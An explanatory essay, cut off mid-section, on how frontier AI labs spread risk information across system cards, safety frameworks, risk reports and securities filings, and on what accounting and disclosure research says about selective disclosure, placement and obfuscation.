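# Selective disclosure across multiple documents and scrutiny of AI safety

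## What do AI companies publish about risk, and what is selective disclosure?

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, across several kinds of document. Selective disclosure means choosing which facts about risk to publish, in which document and how prominently, so that some readers get a partial picture, even if every published sentence is true.

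In a hypothetical case, a lab releases a model and reports, deep in a long system card (the report that accompanies a release), that the model solved 62% of a set of laboratory problems relevant to making a pathogen. The number means little to most people. In its safety framework, a policy published a year earlier, the lab promised that any model scoring above 60% on that test would run behind a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Four months after the release, the lab mentions in a blog post that the filter had annoyed customers by blocking harmless questions, and that it has switched the filter off for business accounts. All three statements are true and public, but someone who reads only the blog post learns just that the product has become less annoying. A reader needs all three documents to learn that a model above the lab's own threshold now runs without the promised safeguard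 for some of its users.

### The documents and their readers

A lab publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what the model can do, how testers probed it for dangerous behaviour and why the lab judged the release acceptable. System cards grew out of the "model card", a short summary that researchers proposed in 2019, and Google DeepMind often still uses the older name. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, and they can do this in a system card.

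A safety framework sets the standard for judging a model's test results. It is a standing policy in which a lab names the abilities that worry it, such as help with biological weapons, and the thresholds at which it will add safeguards. Its natural readers are policymakers, researchers and the lab's own staff, who have to follow it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them set capability thresholds. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one. Companies also revise their frameworks, and the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth since September 2023. Anyone interpreting an old system card therefore first has to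 find the edition that applied at the time.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports for the public and outside reviewers. In them, it argues for a judgement about the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic committed in its own policy to publishing a report every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model, and it acknowledges that the reports have "significant content in common with system cards". The second report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and in it Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

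Companies write blog posts and incident reports for the press and the general public when they have something to announce or explain, with no fixed form or schedule. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but that report is exempt from the state's public-records law. The statute lets the company decide whether to tell the public about the incident.

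Securities filings are the newest of these documents. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The form includes a prospectus for investors, with a "risk factors" section that lists what could harm the company and its shareholders. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and the public version followed on October 26. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported that risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

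Those pages present dangers to the public as dangers to the business, because securities law requires companies to disclose what is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that its models could outpace its safety measures, and lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation as the consequences. Few investors will read that far. Mowshowitz, one of the few writers to go through the filing closely, described such documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as "mostly repetitious boilerplate" that no one will read, while insisting that the important parts still matter.

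Regulators, investors, journalists, researchers, customers and the public all have some stake in these facts, but they differ in what they want to know and which documents they see. In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi (2026) observes that even a single system card has to serve readers with different needs: users look for limits on use, corporate customers for assurance, journalists for an account of the risk that they can cite, and safety researchers for test methods they can compare with another lab's. Regulators hold some reports that nobody else can see. An investor may read only the prospectus, and most of the public will read none of these documents and will rely on what journalists tell them.

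Developers sometimes have good reason to give different information to different readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, and share findings about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. The proposal comes partly from inside the industry, since several of the writers worked at Google DeepMind. Their reasons are still good, because a description of a dangerous ability can help someone misuse it, and a rival could copy a training method. Such a scheme would intentionally give most readers only part of the information.

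### What counts as selective disclosure

Earlier research on corporate environmental reporting used the term. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as the selective disclosure of good news about a company's environmental or social record without full disclosure of the bad, and sum it up as "telling the truth, but not the whole truth". In one of their examples, taken from a list of the worst greenwashers of 2003, the cruise line Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of progress, but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed under Alaska's strict rules. In another, American electric utilities in a voluntary federal programme reported falling greenhouse-gas emissions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. This was legal because the programme let a company report on its successful projects and leave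 out its total emissions.

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, describe much the same behaviour, in which firms disproportionately reveal benign indicators in order to obscure a less impressive overall performance. Lyon and Maxwell write that the firm discloses selectively "so as to create an overly positive corporate image". Both definitions include a motive. For AI labs it is better to leave the motive out, since an outsider can check whether a document gives a partial picture but usually cannot check why. A bad record is also not a reliable sign of selective disclosure. In data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries, Marquis and Toffel found that the more environmentally damaging firms were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to global norms.

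AI companies also choose a fact's placement, meaning which document it appears in and where in that document. A lab that puts a reassuring test result in its launch announcement and a troubling one on page 150 of the system card has published both, but it has still chosen which one most people will see.

Withholding is different because the fact does not appear anywhere. Sometimes a company marks the omission. The contents list of Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", and the company's policy commits it to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, such as trade secrets or public safety. Unmarked omissions are much harder to deal with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed by how much alarming material the company had volunteered in August and was somewhat reassured, but only on the presumption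 that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Obfuscation means disclosing a fact in wording so complex or vague that it is hard to understand. Google DeepMind's framework has a passage on what the company would tell governments about a dangerous model. Google DeepMind writes there that it "may" engage relevant external actors and will "aim to" share relevant information where appropriate. A reader cannot tell from this what the company has committed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks on this point and asked for more precision. The vagueness may not be deliberate, since lawyers hedge out of habit.

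Fragmentation means splitting facts that belong together across several documents, whatever the motive. For example, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the thresholds in its framework. But in the system cards for that model and for Claude Opus 4.5, the company had noted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It then published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to avoid relying on those judgements alone. The threshold, the doubts and the extra analysis were therefore spread across four documents. This is a very innocent example of fragmentation, because Anthropic itself brought the information together in a note on the framework's web page.

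Legal requirements also spread disclosures across documents. Anthropic wants its scaling policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, and says it will address legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic (2026) names it alongside the scaling policy on its Transparency Hub, a website that is another source to check.

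Securities lawyers use "selective disclosure" differently, to mean telling favoured people first. For example, a company warns a few analysts or large investors of poor earnings before it tells everyone else, and they trade on the news. The SEC restricted this practice in 2000 with Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure). As the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) explains, a company that deliberately gives material nonpublic information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish the same information simultaneously. If the company discloses it by accident, it must publish promptly. Filing a form with the SEC satisfies the rule. Regulation FD therefore governs who hears a fact before it becomes public, and doesn't help a reader who overlooks a fact that is already public.

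### Three separate claims

Finding the facts in four documents does not prove that the company hid them. There are three claims here, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that information is scattered, because anyone can compare the documents and see whether the meaning of one depends on another. Showing that readers miss something as a result requires evidence beyond the documents, such as an experiment, a share price that does not move, or a lack of press coverage. The answer can also vary by reader, since a specialist who reads every 186-page report may catch what an investor never sees. The hardest part to judge from outside is whether the company meant readers to miss it. Internal messages could prove intent. Without them, a consistent pattern would be some evidence, with bad results appearing in obscure places while good results of the same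 kind appear in the announcement. Even then, an investigator would need to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as different legal duties, different publication dates, or teams that do not talk to each other.

Anthropic's August risk report is a real case for testing the three claims, and it is quite close to the invented example. In its framework, the company promises to maintain classifiers, automatic filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. In the risk report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The promise and the lapse were therefore scattered across different documents, one of them very long. The effect seems weak, at least among specialists, because *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, identified the gap within a day. As for intent, the post says Anthropic failed to notice the gap earlier, and a company cannot hide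 what it does not know about. But outsiders have little besides Anthropic's own account to tell them when it found out.

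## Why would it matter where a public fact appears?

Scattering facts across several documents does no harm if readers find them all anyway, and the efficient markets hypothesis suggests that they will. Bloomfield (2002), in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, summarises the hypothesis's most common form as the claim that market prices fully reflect all publicly available information. On that view, a fact in a footnote affects prices as much as one in a headline, because enough people read the footnote and trade on it. Another argument covers facts that a company withholds. Readers assume the worst when a company is silent, so it gains nothing by withholding them. If both arguments held, it would not matter where a public fact appears.

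### Why silence should not pay

Economists call the argument about silence "unraveling". *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. Each closed box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the label, print something vaguer or print nothing, but cannot lie. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. If the box held seven, the seller would have promised at least seven and charged more, so a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number.

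Smith illustrates the same process in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each student decides whether to reveal their average, and at first only those with 3.8 or more do. The others lie between 2.0 and 3.8, so an observer guesses that a silent student has 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now look worse than they are, so they reveal their averages too. The guess for the remaining students drops to 2.45, those above 2.45 reveal theirs, and this continues down to the bottom of the scale.

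Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

These proofs need strong assumptions. Grossman's proof assumes that buyers can check every statement, and that neither checking nor communicating takes any money or effort. Grossman knew how demanding that was, and gives the example of a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by putting the patient through four years of medical school. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, and so can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know".

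Milgrom also modelled a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and this version comes closest to the question of placement. Suppose the salesman has ten test results and the buyer can absorb three. The salesman reports the best three. The buyer realises this and assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but can't learn how bad they are. A launch announcement has much the same limit. If a lab has room there for three results, even a very sceptical reader can infer only that the ones it left for the system card are no better than the worst of those three.

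### When readers misjudge silence

Dye asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a manager has the information.

Smith's students can illustrate this too. Suppose that a fifth of them have no transcript and no way to prove it. Their grades average 3.0, like everyone else's, so a student with poor grades can hide among them. Let p be the share without a transcript and T the cut-off below which students with a transcript stay silent. F is the share of transcript-holders below that cut-off, and m is their mean grade. Someone who meets a silent student will then guess:

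(p × 3.0 + (1 − p) × F × m) ÷ (p + (1 − p) × F)

A student exactly at the cut-off does equally well by showing or hiding the transcript, so observers' guess for students who show none must equal T. When p is 0.2, T is about 2.62. The unraveling stops there, and about 31% of the students who have transcripts hide them. Observers guess 2.62 for these students, though their true mean is 2.31.

If a system card has no result for some dangerous ability, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the lab skipped the test or disliked the score. A company can less easily excuse its silence by saying it has no information when everyone knows that it must have some. Smith doubts that Dye's model fits earnings forecasts for this reason, since a firm always has some idea of its earnings. A safety framework that commits a lab to running a particular test should also weaken the excuse, but only among people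 who have read the framework.

The placement of facts creates a similar ambiguity even when a lab has published everything. Someone who reads a blog post and finds no mention of a safeguard cannot tell whether the post leaves it out because the news is bad or because another document covers it. Assuming the worst about every omission would be foolish, because no single document can hold everything.

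Many readers will not notice the gap. *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) models an audience in which some people never think about what is missing and keep their initial opinion. If a fifth of the students' audience behaves like this, students with averages below about 2.33 will stay silent, even though all of them have transcripts and revealing a grade is free.

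Hirshleifer and colleagues cite salad dressing as a real case. Before American rules made fat labelling compulsory in 1994, the brands that listed their fat content were mostly low-fat ones. Once every brand had to list it, the fattier dressings lost market share, which should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found a similar lack of suspicion in an experiment, at least among people who did not get repeated feedback.

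Some people also overlook facts in plain view, which encourages companies to disclose more, because bad news does less damage when part of the audience misses it. In the student example, if a fifth of the audience overlooked grades that were revealed as well as silences, every student would be willing to reveal their grade. Disclosure is incomplete in this model because people notice statements more readily than omissions.

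Bad news does a lab less harm on a page that few people read, so an obscure position may be part of why a lab is willing to publish a result voluntarily. Pressure to move such results into the launch announcement, though meant to make labs more open, could lead them to withhold more.

### What it costs to use a public fact

A reader who knows that something is missing still has to find it. The review *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019; final version 2020) divides the work into three steps, each with its own cost.

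Awareness costs are the effort of learning that a fact exists, for example by watching the SEC's filings database or skimming an annual report for one footnote. Acquisition costs are the effort of getting the document and extracting the fact in a usable form. They are low for a standard form that reports a director's share trades, higher for a detail buried in a footnote, and higher still for something like a manager's tone on a conference call. Integration costs are the effort of then combining the fact with others and working out what it means for a decision. Blankespoor and colleagues admit that the three can be hard to separate. All three take time that the reader could have spent on another document.

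These costs undermine the idea that prices already contain everything public. In the strict version of the theory, "public" means free to process, and company reports are not. Blankespoor and colleagues borrow Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 argument that if prices revealed a costly piece of information at once, nobody could profit from finding it, so nobody would look. Prices therefore have to leave out some of what is in the filings for anyone to earn a living by reading them. Bloomfield's alternative to efficient markets, the incomplete revelation hypothesis, holds that the more a fact costs to extract from public data, the less completely prices reflect it.

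The only difficulty in learning a public fact can be the arithmetic. Investors in corporate bonds pay a markup that used to be included in the transaction price without being stated. They could estimate it from other transactions, but that took work. Cuny, Even-Tov and Watts (2021), in *From Implicit to Explicit*, found that stating the markup affected its size.

A lab's choice of document mainly affects awareness costs. An investor who follows a company's securities filings may not know that its system cards exist, let alone that one of them reports a troubling test result. A result's position within a document also affects awareness costs, since a reader has to skim as far as page 150 to notice a number there. If that number depends on a definition 130 pages earlier, its position raises acquisition costs too.

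Fragmentation repeats the awareness and acquisition costs for every document, but mainly it makes integration harder. In the invented case of the switched-off biology filter, a reader with all three documents open must still notice that the test in the system card is the one in the framework, and that the filter in the blog post is the promised safeguard. This is harder when a lab uses different names for the same thing. As Blankespoor and colleagues point out, making disclosures easier to obtain does little to help readers integrate them, although AI tools that can read a whole set of documents may change that.

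Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002; journal version 2003), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, show how such costs can affect a share price. In their model, every fact is public, but some investors miss whatever is inconspicuous or hard to process. The price is a weighted average of what attentive and inattentive investors believe the share is worth. Suppose a company discloses a large cost only in a footnote. Investors who miss it think a share is worth $100, and those who read it think $80. If 30% miss it, and both groups are equally uncertain about the share's eventual value, the price is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80, or $86. If the company moved the cost to the front page and everyone saw it, the price would fall to $80, even though no new information had become public.

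Hirshleifer and Teoh argue that well-informed traders do not fully correct the price, because betting against the error is risky and cautious traders stop before they have removed it. This answers the common objection that such traders will spot the error and sell until the price is right. Meanwhile, inattentive investors buy because the share looks cheap to them. They do not allow for having missed something, because the mental limits that made them miss it also make that adjustment hard.

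They also quote a press report about JDS Uniphase. The company opened a news release with a "pro forma" profit of $160 million, a measure that lets a firm leave out costs it considers unusual. About 1,000 words later, it reported a loss of $1.3 billion under standard accounting rules. Both numbers were in the same document, so only their order could mislead readers.

Most of this theory is about people who can make money from a neglected fact. An investor who is first to read page 150 can trade on it, while a safety researcher who gets there first may gain only a blog post. Neglected safety facts could therefore stay neglected for longer than financial ones, unless journalists, rivals or campaigners have their own reasons to look. The framework still applies reasonably well to safety. *Information processing costs* (Blankespoor and deHaan, 2025) describes the steps as deciding what information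 one wants, gathering it and interpreting it for a specific decision, which fits a regulator as well as an investor.

### An illustrative example: four facts in four documents

In an invented example, a conclusion about a model's safety depends on four facts, and the lab has put each one in a different document. A reader has a 50% chance of opening each document, independently of the others. Anyone who opens all four reaches the conclusion, and the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If all four facts were in one document, the probability would be 50%.

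Splitting up the facts therefore makes a single reader eight times less likely to succeed, but it can matter much less when there are many readers. If each reader has a 0.9375 chance of failing, the chance that at least one of n readers succeeds is 1 − 0.9375ⁿ, which is about 48% for 10 readers and 99.8% for 100. The table compares this with some variations.

| Arrangement | One reader succeeds | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
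|---|---|---|---|
| All four facts in one document | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Four documents, each opened with probability 0.5 | 6.25% | 48% | 99.8% |
| The same, but only one in five who open all four connects the facts | 1.25% | 12% | 72% |
| The same as the second row, but readers open one of the documents with probability 0.02 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Every document links to the other three, and readers follow the links | 93.75% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

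The third row allows for integration costs, which the basic example ignores by treating opening a document as the same thing as understanding it.

In the fourth row, all the readers skip the same document, so nobody succeeds, and adding more readers like them does not help. This is plausible because people who follow AI safety tend to read the same newsletters and click on the same links. A long legal document written for a different audience is an obvious example of one they might all skip.

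Readers' habits can also make fragmentation harmless. Suppose half the readers are specialists who open every document and the other half open none. Each document still has a 50% chance of reaching a given reader, but 50% of readers find all four facts, the same share as if the lab had put them in one place. Average readership figures for each document would not show whether readers behave this way.

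If all four documents link to each other, a reader who opens any one of them can find the rest, so the chance of success is higher than with a single document. This assumes that readers follow the links. If only one document links to the others, and a reader who opens it follows each link half the time, the chance of success falls to about 21%, which is still more than three times the chance without links.

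The 99.8% is the chance that somebody knows the conclusion, which may be of little use to everyone else. The finder has to write it up, and other people have to hear of the write-up and read it. The write-up is in effect a fifth document that puts the facts together for its readers. If a particular investor has a one in ten chance of seeing it, the investor's chance of learning the conclusion this way is about 10%, and a thousand more specialists would barely change that. The blogger who spotted the gap in Anthropic's classifier within a day mainly helped people who read that sort of blog.

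### When complexity accompanies good news

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, built a model in which a long and difficult disclosure is often a sign of good news rather than bad.

In their model, a manager must disclose a piece of news and wants the share price to be as high as possible. Only some investors, the sophisticated ones, can understand complex documents. The manager chooses between three kinds of disclosure. A simple one reaches everybody but loses detail, so it gets the news across only some of the time. Sophisticated investors learn everything from a complex informative one, and the others learn nothing. An obfuscated one is just as complex but padded with irrelevant detail, so even sophisticated investors often learn little. For instance, a manager with a promising new technology could give a few headline projections, a full technical description,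 or pages of technical material with little bearing on the technology's prospects.

Three further assumptions matter. All investors can see whether a disclosure is complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell whether a complex one is informative or obfuscated. Some managers cannot choose the form of their disclosure, perhaps because of regulation, so investors cannot be sure that a complex document is a tactic. In the main version of the model, the average investor learns more from a complex informative document than from a simple one. In one of the paper's numerical cases, half the investors are sophisticated, and simple and obfuscated disclosures each have a 30% chance of conveying the news to anyone able to understand them. A randomly chosen investor then learns the news 50% of the time from a complex informative disclosure, 30% of the time from a simple one and 15% of the time from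 an obfuscated one.

A manager with excellent news gives the full technical account to get the strongest possible reaction from investors, while one with terrible news obfuscates to get the weakest. A manager with moderately bad news makes a simple disclosure, because sophisticated investors would recognise obfuscation and suspect something worse. Aghamolla and Smith prove that an outcome always exists in which managers make simple disclosures only when the news is moderately bad. In that outcome, the share price falls on average after a simple disclosure and rises after a complex one. If good and bad news are equally likely and equally large, managers also use complex documents more often to inform than to obfuscate.

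The result depends heavily on the readers. When the average investor learns almost as much from simple documents as from complex informative ones, there can also be a second outcome, in which complexity lowers the price on average. When most investors are unsophisticated and learn more from simple documents, managers with good news always keep it simple and those with the worst news obfuscate, which produces the familiar association between complexity and poor performance.

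A 186-page risk report could therefore be the best way to give evaluators good evidence and still be nearly useless to the public. Its length alone does not show which purpose it serves. Obfuscation by some companies also harms honest ones. In the model, the possibility of padding discourages managers from giving a full technical account, because investors who cannot follow the account may mistake it for padding.

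The model fits length and difficulty better than it fits placement. It assumes that every investor sees that a disclosure is complex and draws some conclusion from that. Anybody can see that a report has 186 pages. But someone reading a short, clear blog post has no comparable clue that the decisive test result is in a system card they have never heard of, so they have no reason to be suspicious.

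## Does accounting research show that firms hide bad news by placement?

Accounting researchers have shown that a company can gain by announcing bad news in an obscure place. They disagree about how often companies do this on purpose, and some of the largest studies suggest that companies mostly order their news by importance. Nearly all of this work covers companies listed in the United States. These companies' daily share prices show how investors reacted to a piece of news, and their later results show how bad the news was.

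### Restatements in press releases

The central study, *Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009), is about companies that had to correct their past accounts. Managers used to have a lot of freedom over how to announce such a correction, called a restatement, and the study sorts the announcements by prominence. Some companies put the restatement in the headline of a press release, usually one about nothing else. Others discussed it in the body of a release with a different headline, typically about quarterly earnings. The rest changed the old figures in an earnings release and explained the change in a footnote.

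The researchers started with a government database of restatements for serious irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002. Their final sample had 381 companies, according to a news report by Bansal.

| Where the restatement appeared | Companies | Share price change over 3 days | Share price change up to 20 days after | Companies that shareholders sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 157 | −8.3% | −7.9% | 27% |
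| Body of the release | 189 | −4.0% | −6.4% | 16% |
| Footnote | 35 | −1.5% | −3.2% | 0% |

Prices partly adjusted over time. After three days, companies that used the headline had lost 4.3 percentage points more than those that used the body. After 20 days the gap was 1.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The gap between headline and footnote closed much less, from 6.8 points to 4.7.

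Investors seem to have caused this late fall by reconsidering the original release, not by reacting to fresh news. Companies with no further news in the 20 days lost another 3.7% on average, while those with further news showed no significant drift. Most of the drift was in companies that at least three analysts followed, so professional readers probably did much of the rethinking. After Files and colleagues controlled for how serious the misstatement was, prominence still helped to explain the three-day return but not the longer one. Less prominent placement therefore seems to have delayed the market's reaction more than it permanently prevented it.

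A delay may be enough for a company to avoid a lawsuit. After controlling for other differences, the researchers found that moving the restatement down one level, for example from the headline to the body, cut the odds of a lawsuit by about half. Their explanation, which Bansal quotes, is that a prominent announcement leads to a bigger fall in the share price and "makes it easier to link the decline directly to management actions".

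The main weakness is that the companies chose the placement themselves. Those with the worst errors may have felt obliged to use the headline, and they would have lost more money and faced more lawsuits wherever they had put the news. Files and colleagues controlled for the size of the restatement and the seriousness of the violation, and tried to correct for the companies' choice, but they could control only for what an outsider can see. The footnote group also had only 35 companies. If each had a 5% risk of being sued, there would still have been about a one in six chance that none was.

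Later work on restatements has produced mixed evidence. Furchtgott and Partnoy (2012), in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, studied more than 1,600 companies between 2003 and 2009 and found that some managers bundled restatements with other announcements to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. They also found signs that managers adapted to a 2005 Supreme Court decision that required shareholders to show that a misstatement caused their loss. This is harder to show if the share price fell on a day with several pieces of news. The apparent response to the decision is fairly good evidence of motive, because the court changed the legal incentive without changing the companies' errors.

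By contrast, *Do stealth restatements convey material information?* compares restatements that companies disclosed only in a regular annual or quarterly report with those they reported on Form 8-K, the SEC form for important events between regular reports. Restatements disclosed only in regular reports were less likely to affect net income or involve an SEC investigation. Share prices fell when companies used Form 8-K but did not react to the other restatements, either at the filing date or over the next 22 trading days. The price drift that Files and colleagues found appeared within 20 days, so the lack of drift here suggests that most of these restatements did not matter much. Another possibility is that investors continued to miss them.

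The dissertation *SEC regulation and the strategic disclosure of accounting restatements* examines restatements after August 2004, when the SEC began to require a separate 8-K filing for them. It found that the restatements companies packaged with earnings releases were mostly small ones that reduced income. The dissertation treats this as consistent with an attempt to lessen the impact of bad news, but one would also expect a company to mention a small correction in passing.

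### Footnotes and the face of the accounts

A company's accounts consist of a few main tables, called the face of the accounts, and many pages of footnotes. In *The Impact of Recognition Versus Disclosure on Financial Information*, Clor-Proell and Maines (2014) tested experimentally whether a figure's placement affects the figure itself. They asked chief financial officers and controllers, who run a company's accounting, to estimate a contingent liability (a cost that may or may not arise). The estimate would appear either on the face of the accounts or in a footnote.

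Managers from public companies put less thought into the footnote figure and biased it more, so they reported a lower liability there. Managers from private companies gave similar figures in both places. The two groups' estimates on the face of the accounts were about the same. Clor-Proell and Maines attribute the difference to stock market pressure, which private companies do not have.

A diligent reader can find a figure in an obscure position by reading the footnote, but can't make up for a figure that is too low. The experiment also shows that a footnote can be unreliable without being dishonest, since part of the problem was that managers took less care. One limit, common in experiments, is that the managers were not reporting on their own companies with their own lawyers and auditors watching. Another is that managers of public and private companies may differ in ways besides their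 exposure to the market.

The effect of placement on readers is easier to study when nobody chooses the placement. Michels (2012), in *Disclosure Versus Recognition*, found such a case in the accounting rules for fires and natural disasters. A company must include a hurricane loss in its accounts if the hurricane strikes just before the accounting period ends. If it strikes just after the period ends but before the accounts come out, the company reports the loss only in a footnote and includes it in the accounts a quarter later. When Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005, the shoe retailer Bakers Footwear reported its loss in a footnote, while the clothing retailer Citi Trends, whose period ended later, had to include the loss in its accounts.

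Michels formed 77 such pairs from company filings between 1994 and 2011. The main test compared how share prices moved over the three days around the date when a company first put a number on its loss. For a loss worth 1% of a company's assets, the price fell by about 10% if the loss was going into the accounts and by about 1% if it was only in a footnote. The 1% fall was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference remained when the footnote gave an exact figure instead of a range, so vagueness does not explain it. Investors in the footnote companies seem to have reacted late, around the next earnings announcement, when the loss entered the accounts. This delayed reaction was weaker if at least one analyst followed the company.

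The effect is suspiciously large. A one-off loss of 1% of a company's assets should not normally reduce its share value by a tenth, so investors may have overreacted to the losses in the accounts, or the matched companies may have differed in some way that the study did not account for. In the published version, Michels concedes that the accounting treatment alone may not explain such a large gap. The sample also leaves out 117 companies that said they could not estimate their loss.

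Other evidence on footnotes is less clear. Michels cites a 2012 working paper by Bratten and colleagues, who found no significant difference between how investors treated leases in footnotes and leases in the accounts. *Issues in the Recognition versus Disclosure of Financial Information Debate* (2016) calls the evidence on market effects "not straightforward". Some investors probably neglect some footnotes for a while.

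### Missing figures and difficult prose

Two other lines of research often come up in this debate, although neither measures placement. One studies withholding, in which companies leave figures out. *Strategic Use of Volume of Financial Items in 10-K Reports* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample of 106,831 10-Ks, the annual reports that American public companies file with the SEC, from 1976 to 2011. Compustat, a commercial database, records up to 440 figures for an industrial company, such as depreciation or pension expense. The average report contained 78% of the figures that applied to the company's industry. The researchers treated a company as reporting abnormally few figures if it fell below its industry's average for the year.

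Companies that reported fewer figures did worse afterwards. A company that reported about 20 fewer figures than its industry average (one standard deviation) had lower earnings the next year, by 0.17% of its assets, or about 4% of a typical company's earnings. Shares in the tenth of companies with the fewest income-statement figures returned about 4.5 percentage points less over a year than shares in the tenth with the most, even after the researchers allowed for known methods of flattering earnings. Investors had apparently not recognized that missing figures were a sign of worse results to come.

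Cheng, Fu and colleagues believe that managers were hiding bad news. Nearly all of the pattern came from the income statement, which is the part investors watch most closely. The pattern was stronger where profits were volatile and where fewer analysts followed the company. Companies that had just matched or barely beaten the previous year's earnings, and so might have stretched to do it, also reported fewer figures. But that last effect is only 0.2 percentage points, or about a third of one figure out of a possible 157. A company may also omit a figure because it is suppressing it, has merged it with another or has nothing to report.

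The other line of research is about readability. It measures obfuscation, because a sentence can be hard to understand wherever it stands, including in the first paragraph. The usual yardstick is the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

In 2008 Li reported that companies with poor earnings write annual reports that are harder to read, and many researchers followed with similar studies. Li measured readability with the Fog index, which rises with sentence length and the share of long words. A report that averages 25 words per sentence, with 20% long words, scores 18, while one with 15 words per sentence and 10% long words scores 10.

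*Firms obscure bad news in financial reports, study suggests* (Brown, 2019) describes a study by Kim, Wang and colleagues of 52,879 annual reports that 7,012 companies filed between 1994 and 2014. Their software flagged long words but ignored common business terms such as "corporation" and "telecommunications". Companies with less readable reports had a significantly higher risk of a share price crash. The link was stronger among poor performers, and also where the chief executive held more stock options. Wang's explanation is that managers can hide bad news behind complex writing until so much has built up that it all comes out at once.

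The link between hard-to-read reports and crashes may have an innocent explanation in the complexity of the business. A company with failing subsidiaries, disputed contracts and unusual debts will be hard to describe and more likely to crash, even if its managers write as plainly as they can. Bloomfield made a similar objection to Li's study in 2008, that bad news might simply be harder to describe. In *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, Efretuei and Hussainey (2023) reviewed 126 articles and concluded that the main difficulty is still separating obfuscation from business complexity.

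The results are mixed. Merkley found that managers adjust what they write about research and development to inform readers, but found signs of obfuscation in what they write about earnings. Kubick and colleagues found no opportunism in the readability of tax footnotes. Guay and colleagues found that managers of companies with complex reports voluntarily publish extra information to help readers understand them, which suggests that these managers aren't trying to confuse readers.

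### Evidence that order informs

The most direct challenge to the idea that companies hide bad news is *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?* by Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018). They counted the positive and negative words in each sentence of 62,545 quarterly earnings releases from 2005 to 2012, then divided each release into five equal parts.

Good news comes first on average. In the first fifth of the text, positive words outnumbered negative ones by 0.32% of all words. In the last fifth, negative words outnumbered positive ones by 0.81%. Without the researchers' further analysis, this pattern would suggest that companies hide bad news at the end.

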